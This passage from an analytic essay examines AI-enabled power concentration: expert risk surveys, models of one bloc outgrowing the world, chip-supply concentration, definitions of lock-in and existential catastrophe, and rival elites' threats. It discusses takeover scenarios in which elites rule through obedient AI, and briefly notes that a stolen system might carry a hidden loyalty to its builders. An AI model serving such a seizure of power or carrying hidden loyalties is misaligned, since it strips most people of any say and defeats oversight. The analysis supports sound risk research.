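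Taken literally, the threshold of 25 is a number of people, not regimes, so two rival elites of 11 people each would fall below it. The 23% therefore does not estimate the chance that one ruler or group defeats all the others.

A much larger group of experts also ranks concentration of power among the most serious risks from AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Experts rated only the risks they had expertise in. "Power centralization" came fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5, practically level with the top three risks, which all averaged 3.49. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization.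 Only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often, at 26.8%.

On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and an 11% chance with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The same countermeasures cut the estimate for competition between AI developers from about 17% to 7%, so the experts seem to have found concentrated power harder to deal with. One of them explained that the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

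The experts' 18% applies to a broad category that includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a takeover. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. One expert might have been thinking of very unequal profits and another of a permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The study is good evidence that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond the few researchers who study coups, but it is weak evidence of how likely a coup is.

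### How a lead grows

An elite that seized one country would still face all the others. If every economy grew at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes would never change. A country with eight times its neighbour's output would still have eight times as much after a thousand years.

Unequal rates have a dramatic effect when growth is fast. Suppose that a bloc with a quarter of world output doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world takes two years to double. The bloc starts with a third as much output as everyone else combined. After *t* years, the ratio is

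(1/3) × 2^(*t*/2)

The bloc overtakes the rest after about three years. It has 91% of world output after ten years and passes 99% after about 16. By then the others produce almost 300 times as much as they did at the start, so they haven't become poor in absolute terms.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson gives a reason why growth rates might diverge. Today, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its output on machines that do the work, use what they produce to buy more machines, and grow faster and faster. In Davidson's simplest model, which leaves out trade and copying, a country's percentage growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, so the country that starts out largest eventually produces almost everything. Davidson calls the work speculative and notes that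 most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

If growth keeps accelerating, being slightly behind also matters more over time. Suppose that the leader's output grows as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula would give infinite output. A rival that follows the same path one year later has an output of 1/(*T* + 1 − *t*). The leader's output divided by the rival's is then

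1 + 1/(*T* − *t*)

| Time left before *T* | Leader's output divided by rival's | Time until the leader's output next doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 | 5 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 6 months |
| 0.1 years | 11 | 18 days |

The rival stays exactly one year behind, so the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's is the factor by which the leader's output has grown over the past year, and that factor keeps rising.

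No economy can reach infinite output, so growth must stop accelerating at some point. If the fastest possible rate were one doubling a year, a rival one year behind would end up with half the leader's output and stay at half while both grew. If output could double every month, the same one-year lead would make the leader about 4,000 times as large as the rival. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

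There is some evidence that AI research could accelerate in this way before the wider economy did. Chan and colleagues use a quantity, *r*, that compares how fast an automated research workforce would grow with how fast further progress gets harder. Progress is steady if *r* is 1, accelerates if it is above 1, and slows if it is below 1, in which case a fixed lag matters less and less. The central estimates they cite for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, though the data are limited and the estimates assume that AI does all the research.

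Those estimates are about software, which a developer can copy almost instantly. Mines, power stations and factories take time to build, so a country could be years ahead in AI research but still have only a modest economic lead.

### Trade and copying

Davidson considers several objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. One is that countries trade, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by itself.

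Davidson thinks the leader in AI might get that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. A single company would have much further to go, since Hadshar reports that none now earns 1% of world output. Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to be able to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible".

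No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output by two-thirds. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its old level in about 19 months. An ambitious ruler might accept that temporary loss, or threaten to end trade to get better terms.

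Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. To stop its rivals from doing the same, a leading country would have to keep its inventions secret and prevent its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and materials, most of which are in other countries. If American AI helped German factories build better robots, many of the new robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

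How quickly followers could copy the leader's technology depends on what AI they have. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic argues that human engineers would copy at human speed however fast the leader advanced. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times as fast as usual, a foreign team that needed a year to reproduce a product would finish about 100 years of ordinary progress behind. Davidson replies that the followers would have AI too, perhaps bought from the leader, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing. The critic answers that AI six months behind the leader's would be far slower. Davidson accepts that a country like Germany might therefore be unable to catch up during the burst of AI progress, but he expects the burst to end. Germany would then have AI almost as good as the leader's, and perhaps several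 years of industrial growth to use it.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast the leader could build factories and robots in those six months. If the leader had a quarter of the world's useful machinery and doubled it every three months while everyone else's stock stayed the same, it would have 57% after six months and could then cut the others off. If doubling took a year, it would have only 32%. The critic expects growth to be fast enough for the leader to pass half. Davidson is unsure that machinery could double within three months so soon after the burst of AI progress.

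Other companies and governments might also demand a share. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. If the leading AI company offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and work with the second-best AI company. The critic thinks a company with superintelligence would find a way around this, perhaps by outbidding ASML for its suppliers. Governments could also tax foreign-owned factories on their soil, if they were still strong enough to collect the tax.

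A coup would make it more likely that one country outgrew the rest. American companies now compete to sell abroad, and many Americans would object to making everyone poorer, including themselves, in order to dominate the world. A small group that controlled the government and economy through obedient AI could stop companies from selling abroad and ignore public objections. Davidson mentions this possibility, but thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips and outgrow the authoritarian countries together.

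Such an alliance might not stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Repeating this gives blocs of 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 people, neither of whom has a majority. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and a single country could use its government to stop a faction from breaking away. An alliance of rival elites would have no shared ideology or government, so its members would need some other guarantee, such as a treaty enforced by AI.

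### Who has the chips

A follower that copied the leader's AI would still need chips to run it, and few companies make them or own them in large numbers. Competition regulators often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83% of AI chip sales, which alone contributes 6,889. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google split two-thirds of the world's AI computing power equally, they would together contribute only about 1,480. Selling AI chips is therefore close to a monopoly, while several large companies share the computing power.

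Nvidia and the three cloud companies are all American, so a US president who could direct them would control far more computing power than any of their chief executives does. This supports the view that a head of government is more likely than a chief executive to become the ruler. But TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, is Taiwanese, and ASML is Dutch, so an American ruler would still depend on foreigners for new chips, at least until the United States could make its own.

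*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes keeping data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. This would make it harder for one democracy to dominate the others. It would give less protection to countries outside the group, which might face a bloc with nearly all the world's advanced chips.

Theft could narrow a lead in software. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on this risk. Christiano thinks that if a leading AI company built very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. But a stolen system would soon be out of date if the leader kept improving its own, and it might contain a hidden loyalty to the people who built it.

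The critic in the LessWrong discussion expects theft to become harder as AI takes over research. Spies would have nobody to recruit in a laboratory with no human staff, and the leader's AI might be much better at protecting computers than a rival's AI is at breaking into them. If so, rivals might stay close only until the leader's progress began to accelerate.

### Running out of room

Growth at these rates could not last long on Earth. In the 16 years it takes the fast-growing bloc to pass 99%, its output increases about 88,000-fold, to some 22,000 times what the whole world produced at the start. At today's energy use per unit of output, producing that much would take more than twice the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Greater efficiency could raise the limit a good deal but would not remove it.

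If rival elites kept secure control of their own land and minerals, the leader would reach the physical limits on its output first, and the others would then catch up until each one's output depended on what it owned. A leader could avoid this by taking resources that nobody had claimed. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have an overwhelming economic advantage.

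Davidson is unsure how unevenly the solar system would be divided. A country with 60% of world output might take more than 90% of the new resources because it got there first. If it took only about 60%, going into space could preserve its lead but would not make it dominant. Even an elite that controlled the solar system might not be able to rule colonies around other stars, because defence there may be easier than attack.

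Davidson sets military intervention aside, but the commitment problem would give rivals that were falling behind a reason to attack first. In the example of the fast-growing bloc, the other countries together outproduce it for about three years, so they would have some time to act. They would have much less if growth kept accelerating. With a one-year lag, the leader is twice as large as its rival one year before *T* and 11 times as large less than 11 months later, so a rival that waited until the gap was alarming might act too late.

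A country could outgrow the others without breaking any treaty or threatening anyone, which would make it hard for an alliance to agree on when to fight. Its rivals might also start an unnecessary war out of fear, since they couldn't be sure that the country's growth would continue.

A bloc with 99% of world output might still be unable to rule the rest. When the fast-growing bloc in the example reaches that share, the others produce almost 300 times as much as they did at the start, which could pay for a very large nuclear arsenal. If the bloc had no reliable defence against nuclear weapons, its rivals could remain independent. If it had one, it might have been able to dominate them long before it reached 99%.

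## Whether an unfinished contest counts as lock-in, and what would be lost

A bloc that could outproduce its rivals but not disarm them might face them for centuries without anyone winning. Most people on every side might already have lost any say in the outcome. Their exclusion from power could then be locked in even if who will end up with that power is still undecided.

### The definitions applied to three outcomes

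The table applies the main definitions of lock-in to three cases in which the rulers' AI systems are loyal: one group rules the world, a few rivals share a planet, or rivals hold separate regions of space. One row uses a loose definition from the LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways*, under which lock-in only requires some feature of the world, usually a bad one, to become stable for centuries or longer.

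| Definition | One group rules everything | A few rivals share a planet | Rivals hold separate regions of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: key aspects are almost impossible to change | Yes for the subjects, no for the ruler | Yes for the subjects, less clear for the rivals | Yes for the division, but each ruler can change their own region |
| *AGI and Lock-in*: uncertainty about a feature has fallen a lot | Yes, if the ruler's values are now predictable | Yes for who is shut out, no for who wins | Yes for the lack of a common government, perhaps not for values |
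| Global value lock-in, from the same study: no powerful actor will adopt values from outside a small set | Yes, if the ruler's values are stable | Yes, if every rival's values are stable | Yes, if values are stable in every region |
| Finnveden's short version: a property will very probably last a very long time | Yes, if the regime is secure | No for the contest, yes for "some elite rules" | Yes for the borders, if defence is much easier than attack |
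| *Here Are The Pathways*: stable for centuries or longer | Yes, if the regime lasts that long | Possibly even for the contest | Yes, if the borders last that long |
| MacAskill: persistent path-dependence | Yes, even if the ruler might one day give up power | Yes, if losing the other contenders changes how good the future is likely to be | Yes, because the first division shapes all later ones |
| Riedel: an AGI singleton has stable values | Yes, if an AGI with stable values is in charge | No | Only within each region |

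Riedel's condition is sufficient for lock-in but not necessary, so a "no" in the last row doesn't rule out lock-in. The other answers for a shared planet differ mostly because the definitions apply to different features of the same world.

### Ten value systems and two survivors

Suppose ten value systems each had a 10% chance of governing the long-run future. Two elites then automate their economies and armies and defeat everyone else. Each has an even chance of eventually defeating the other.

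Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.3 bits of uncertainty and two have 1, so about 70% of the uncertainty is gone before the last war begins. As in the earlier example of the ten constitutions, a good deal of lock-in has already happened by the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, even though nobody can predict the winner. It is also a global value lock-in if neither elite will ever adopt one of the eight defeated value systems.

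That proviso matters a lot. If whichever elite won had a 40% chance of later converting to one of those eight, the two surviving systems would each have a 30% chance of prevailing in the end and the other eight would have 5% each, so all ten would remain possible. The defeated people would still be powerless, but the winners might eventually adopt their values. A war can therefore lock people out of power without locking out their values, which would be a different kind of lock-in.

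By Ord's test, the subjects of the two elites live in a locked-in world, because they can't bring a third party into government. The elites could bring one in by sharing power, but each might be afraid to do so alone, because an elite that gave its population a veto over the army might lose the next war to the one that didn't. Each elite's freedom to change course then depends on a deal with the other.

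Rulers could also give up that freedom deliberately. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might choose to be certain of the faith whatever the evidence, and a political extremist might choose permanent devotion to the party as proof of loyalty. If the supporters of two warring elites demanded such proof from their leaders, those leaders would no longer want to change the outcome, and no one else could.

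MacAskill's test also depends on how good the surviving value systems are. Suppose the ten value systems score 1 through 10, for an average of 5.5. If only the systems that score 1 and 2 survive, the average drops to 1.5. The defeat of the other eight is then a disaster, and it hardly matters which of the two wins afterward. If the systems that score 1 and 10 survive instead, uncertainty about who will rule has fallen by just as much, but the average is still 5.5. There is no reason to expect a better or worse future than before, and how good the future turns out to be depends almost entirely on who wins the last war.

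### Being locked in and heading there

The two elites might also be on a lock-in trajectory towards rule by one of them. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the process in which leaders use each period in power to secure a longer one.

If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the last, 17 successful periods take the leaders past a million years. With a 90% chance of success in each period, they have a 17% chance of completing all 17. With a 99% chance, that rises to 84%. If the risk of failure instead starts at 10% and halves each period, they have an 81% chance. So to be likely to last that long, the leaders need a risk that is very small from the start or keeps falling. Either is harder to achieve for an elite whose rival spends the same decades getting better at attacking it.

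The point of no return could come before the technology that makes lock-in possible. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have passed it. Their constitution helped liberal values survive and gain power for over 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the very long run. But a lock-in trajectory has to make lock-in likely, and it is hard to believe that anything in 1789 did. At most, the founders took an early step toward an outcome that later events made likely.

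A more general argument is that almost any society will end up in a stable state if it has long enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this a solid reason to expect society to stabilise some of its features eventually. If the chance of entering a stable state is 0.1% a year, the chance of having entered one after 1,000 years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 5,000 years it is over 99%.

The weak premise is that the yearly chance of entering a stable state never falls towards zero. People might learn to prevent takeovers, or spread power so widely that nobody could concentrate it again. If the chance began at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of ever entering a stable state would be only about 13%.

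Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a partial answer. They argue that if every stable state that is possible now became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest society had already stabilised to some degree. This is fair, but a society can be stable in this sense without an elite ruling it, as a civilisation that had made dictatorship permanently impossible would be.

The argument also doesn't establish which stable state comes first. Suppose that each year a contest between two elites has a 0.05% chance of ending in conquest, a 0.03% chance of settling into a permanent division, and a 0.02% chance of giving way to a broad government that lasts. In the long run, the chances of these outcomes are 50%, 30% and 20%. If all three yearly chances were ten times higher, the contest would end sooner, but the long-run chances would barely change. Knowing whether such a contest leads towards rule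 by one elite would require comparing the yearly rates, which nobody has measured.

### How demanding permanence is

A stable state that people might still overthrow isn't permanent. If a regime has a constant chance *p* of falling each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A regime with a 0.1% yearly risk of falling has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million. That risk includes every way the regime could fall, from a coup or a change of heart to a fault in its AI. If there were ten independent and equally likely dangers, the yearly risk from each would have to be about one in a hundred million.

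No track record could show that a young regime was this safe. After *n* years without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb lets one be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. A regime that had survived for 1,000 years might still have a yearly risk of 0.3%. Ruling out a yearly risk above one in ten million would take 30 million years.

Anyone who calls a new regime permanent is therefore relying on a theory of how its machines and institutions work. Suppose an observer is 80% sure of a theory that puts the annual risk of the regime ending at one in ten million, and thinks the annual risk is 0.1% if the theory is wrong. The observer should then give the regime a 72% chance of lasting a million years. Most of the doubt is about the theory, so making the machines even more reliable would hardly raise that figure. But if the regime were still standing after 5,000 years,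 the observer could be more than 99% sure that the theory was right. A regime could therefore be locked in from its first day, yet nobody might have good reason to be confident of it for thousands of years.

A permanent contest is even harder to achieve than a permanent regime. The yearly risk of it ending would include victory by either side, a merger, a revolution and mutual destruction, and each elite would be trying to bring about at least one of these. If attack became nearly impossible, the elites might keep their territories forever, but they would have little left to fight over.

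People outside the two elites could be excluded from power for much longer than the contest lasts. The contest would end if one elite conquered the other, or if the two merged or signed a treaty, but their subjects would still have no say. That would change only if people outside both elites gained power, so this exclusion is the feature of an unfinished contest most likely to be locked in already.

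### When this would be an existential catastrophe

Permanent rule by an elite could be pleasant or horrible, so it isn't bad by definition. The usual test is whether it would be an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects the best-known definitions. In 2002 Bostrom defined existential risks as those that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2012 he specified its potential for "desirable future development". The change matters if, for example, a ruler wanted to fill galaxies with monuments. That civilisation might grow as large as any could, but few people would call its growth desirable. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

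Someone living through a takeover could not be sure that it met these tests. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers an AI-assisted worldwide totalitarian takeover that seems very likely to be permanent. If an existential catastrophe must actually destroy a large fraction of the future's value, a witness can't know that this is one, because the dictatorship might turn out to be short. The alternative is to define the catastrophe by the loss of *expected* value, which the witness can at least estimate.

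The choice of test affects when a contest between elites counts as a catastrophe. Suppose that a future in which many groups shared power would be worth 100 on average, while elite A would create a future worth 60 and elite B one worth 2. Once only A and B remain, with even odds of winning, the expected value is 31. By the expected-value test, 69% of the value is already lost at that point, and a victory for A would be a partial recovery. By the actual-outcome test, the loss depends on who wins the war. It is 98% if B wins and 40% if A wins, and people could disagree about whether 40% is large enough to count as a catastrophe.

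Greaves leans towards expected value, with some hesitation. One reason is that almost any act could turn out to have terrible effects. Helping someone across a road might change who is born, and so lead to a dictatorship a century later, but it would be odd to call the help a catastrophe. Greaves also suggests that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. If so, the catastrophe could also happen under Ord's test while the contest was still going on.

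The figure of 100 is only a yardstick, and a future without an elite would not necessarily achieve everything it could. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, reports that MacAskill once thought the future would achieve less than 1% of its possible value on average, if humanity survived, and now thinks it would achieve 5% to 10%. On that view, an elite that ruined everything would destroy most of the value people could realistically expect, which is only a small part of the value that is possible. An elite with exactly the right values could do far better than the average future, so it matters how likely such an elite is.

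Ruin isn't the worst possibility. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) describe four kinds of path for the long-run future: civilisation could stay roughly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change fundamentally through new technology, or spread into space. They think the first is unlikely. Elites with automated economies would start on the path of fundamental change, and could then spread into space or suffer a catastrophe.

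On most paths, the worst outcome is that population and output fall to zero. Baum and colleagues point out that people's total experience can fall below zero, so that life as a whole is worse than unconsciousness. They doubt this is true of humanity today. But a small group that controlled very powerful technology could enslave or torture people on a scale no past ruler could manage. If that became permanent, it would be worse than extinction under some ethical views.

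### Whether several elites would preserve more than one

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view that any ruler with superintelligent advisers would eventually work out what is good and then do it, though they found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts held it. If the view were right, the number of elites would make little difference. But politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong, and a ruler could use an AI the same way. Two rulers who did reflect with open minds might still end up far apart, because they would start from different intuitions and trust different arguments. And if there is a moral truth, it may seem so strange to people that they would rather not act on it.

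Great wealth doesn't seem to make people generous enough to solve the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about how rulers a million times richer would behave.

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between groups with different values. Suppose one group wants a comfortable human society and has little use for distant galaxies, while another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The first could take the Milky Way and the second everything else, and each would get nearly all it wanted. Groups could also use the same resources to serve both their goals. If one cared only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might create beings with plenty of both.

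Two elites could make such a deal, while a single ruler would have nobody to make it with. But the elites would gain less from it if both wanted ever more of everything. Two rulers who each wanted to fill the universe with worship of a different god would have almost nothing to offer each other, even though they agree that worship matters most. Either could make a better bargain with a ruler who cared mainly about nature. The elites' subjects would also own nothing to trade, so their values would count only if one of the elites happened to share them.

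Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people would need to hold power for a near-best future to be likely. In its main model, most powerholders are easily satisfied with resources close to home. A few have the right values and want to use the whole universe well, while a few others want all of it for something incompatible. Space is auctioned, and the two ambitious groups split the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

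If *p* is the share of people with the right ambitious values, *q* the share with incompatible ones, and *N* the number of powerholders, the model implies that the right values can expect to get this fraction of the total:

*p* / (*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

In the essay's example, *p* and *q* are both 1 in 10,000. With one powerholder the fraction is 0.01%. A second powerholder doubles the expected value, but the fraction is still only 0.02%. It rises to 0.25% with 25 powerholders and 43% with 10,000, close to the maximum of 50%.

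This all depends on how rare the right values are. The essay roughly estimates *p* at between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million. If those values were common and incompatible ambitions were rare, a handful of rulers might be enough.

Having few rulers also makes it harder to fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each ruler gets *m* units of satisfaction from every dollar anyone spends on a shared ideal, and 1 unit from a dollar spent on a private project. If *N* rulers each put a dollar into the ideal, each gives up 1 unit and gains *mN*, which is worthwhile only if *N* is at least 1/*m*. Two rulers would fund the ideal only if each valued it at least half as much as a private project, while a thousand would fund it even if each valued it a thousandth as much.

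The best argument for having several elites instead of one is that rulers who disagree with one another as equals could think better. A sole dictator may live among people and AI systems that depend on the dictator's favour and never argue seriously. According to the essay, most of the benefit would probably come from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, or from one like-minded group to several. By that reasoning, a coup by a company's leaders together with a head of state might be less bad than a coup by either alone.

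However, rulers can learn this way only if they talk to one another. Two elites on the edge of war might treat every argument from the other side as propaganda and silence anyone at home who repeated it.

When costs and benefits are both counted, the best number of powerholders in the essay's models is roughly 10,000 to a million, far more than any of the rival-elite scenarios would leave. Forethought warns that this result depends heavily on guesses, and suspects that the best number is higher. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, but a few people who seized power together would probably be much more alike. MacAskill adds that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. So a few elites would probably be worse than the models suggest, although a single ruler who won the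 same kind of struggle could be just as bad.

### Threats and war

Having several elites also creates a danger that a sole ruler wouldn't face. Suppose one elite cares about animals and another doesn't. The second could threaten to breed and torture huge numbers of animals unless the first handed over territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the first elite ends up worse off than if the second had never existed, whether or not it gives in. Rulers with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and so might lose most of their resources even if no one ever carries out a threat.

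If rulers did carry out threats, they could do a lot of damage with a small share of resources. If harm weighs ten times as heavily as an equal amount of good, then spending 9% of resources on carrying out threats and 91% on good things would produce a total value of almost zero. If harm weighs a hundred times as heavily, 1% would have about the same effect. Someone who thinks that harms and benefits weigh about equally has much less reason to fear threats than to fear a sole ruler with bad values.

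Laws against threats might solve this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that groups with different values would agree on such laws or keep to them. They have not studied threats in depth, and little public research exists because writing about threats could encourage people to make them. How much value several elites would preserve depends heavily on this problem.

*The value of moral diversity* also considers powerholders who would destroy everything if they could, perhaps by triggering a physical catastrophe that spread across the galaxy. It guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would do this. If so, the chance that two randomly chosen rulers would include such a person is at most 0.02%. The risk is a reason not to give such power to millions of people separately, but it hardly counts against giving it to two elites. Ordinary rulers who made threats and misjudged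 each other would be a bigger danger.

The damage from a war on Earth could last even if people survived it. Baum and colleagues tentatively think that if a disaster destroyed both farming and industry, the survivors would probably farm again, but they put the chance of industry returning at about even. Humanity has industrialised only once, and the most accessible coal and oil are gone. These estimates are for human survivors, but an elite's machines might rebuild much faster if enough of them survived.

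In space, an unfinished contest might steadily waste resources. Baum and colleagues expect the first colonies to develop without competition. Once the good locations were full, populations might spend more on defence and conquest, which would leave a smaller civilisation than the same resources could otherwise support.

Whether a wasteful division is better than having a winner depends on how much extra resources are worth, and moral views differ on this. Suppose elite A's plans are good and elite B's are worthless. If they fight to the end at even odds, A has a 50% chance of getting everything. If they divide everything equally and each spends 30% of its half on arms forever, A is sure to have 35% of the total to use. Someone who thinks twice the resources are worth twice as much should prefer the fight, leaving aside the damage it does. But if value grows with the square root of resources,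 35% of the resources produces 59% of the possible value, so the division is better.

### Stability worth having

People might also want some kinds of lock-in, such as permanently ruling out tyranny. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give basic human rights as an example of something people might want to make permanent. They also point out that a society may need some stability to ensure that nobody ever locks in bad values.

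Their preferred compromise is an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. It might use the same loyal AI, stored goals and tests that a dictator would use, but to protect a procedure instead of an outcome. The technology is therefore hard to ban without losing something valuable. For the same reason, an institution built to protect elections could become a tool of permanent rule if someone changed its goal early on.

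Any elite can believe that its own lock-in would be good. MacAskill notes that it might seem reckless to leave a free society open to a future fascist takeover, but a fascist could say the same about leaving a fascist regime open to liberal democracy. The danger of a takeover is equally an argument for lock-in on both sides, so it can't show which of them should win.

A more useful test is whether people living under a permanent rule can still change the things that matter to them. Two elites might permanently agree not to build a weapon that could destroy a star, and nobody would lose much by being unable to repeal that. The same treaty might also guarantee that the inhabitants of each region could vote out their government. But if it left each elite in command of its own automated army, the inhabitants would have no way to remove a ruler who lost the vote and refused to leave.
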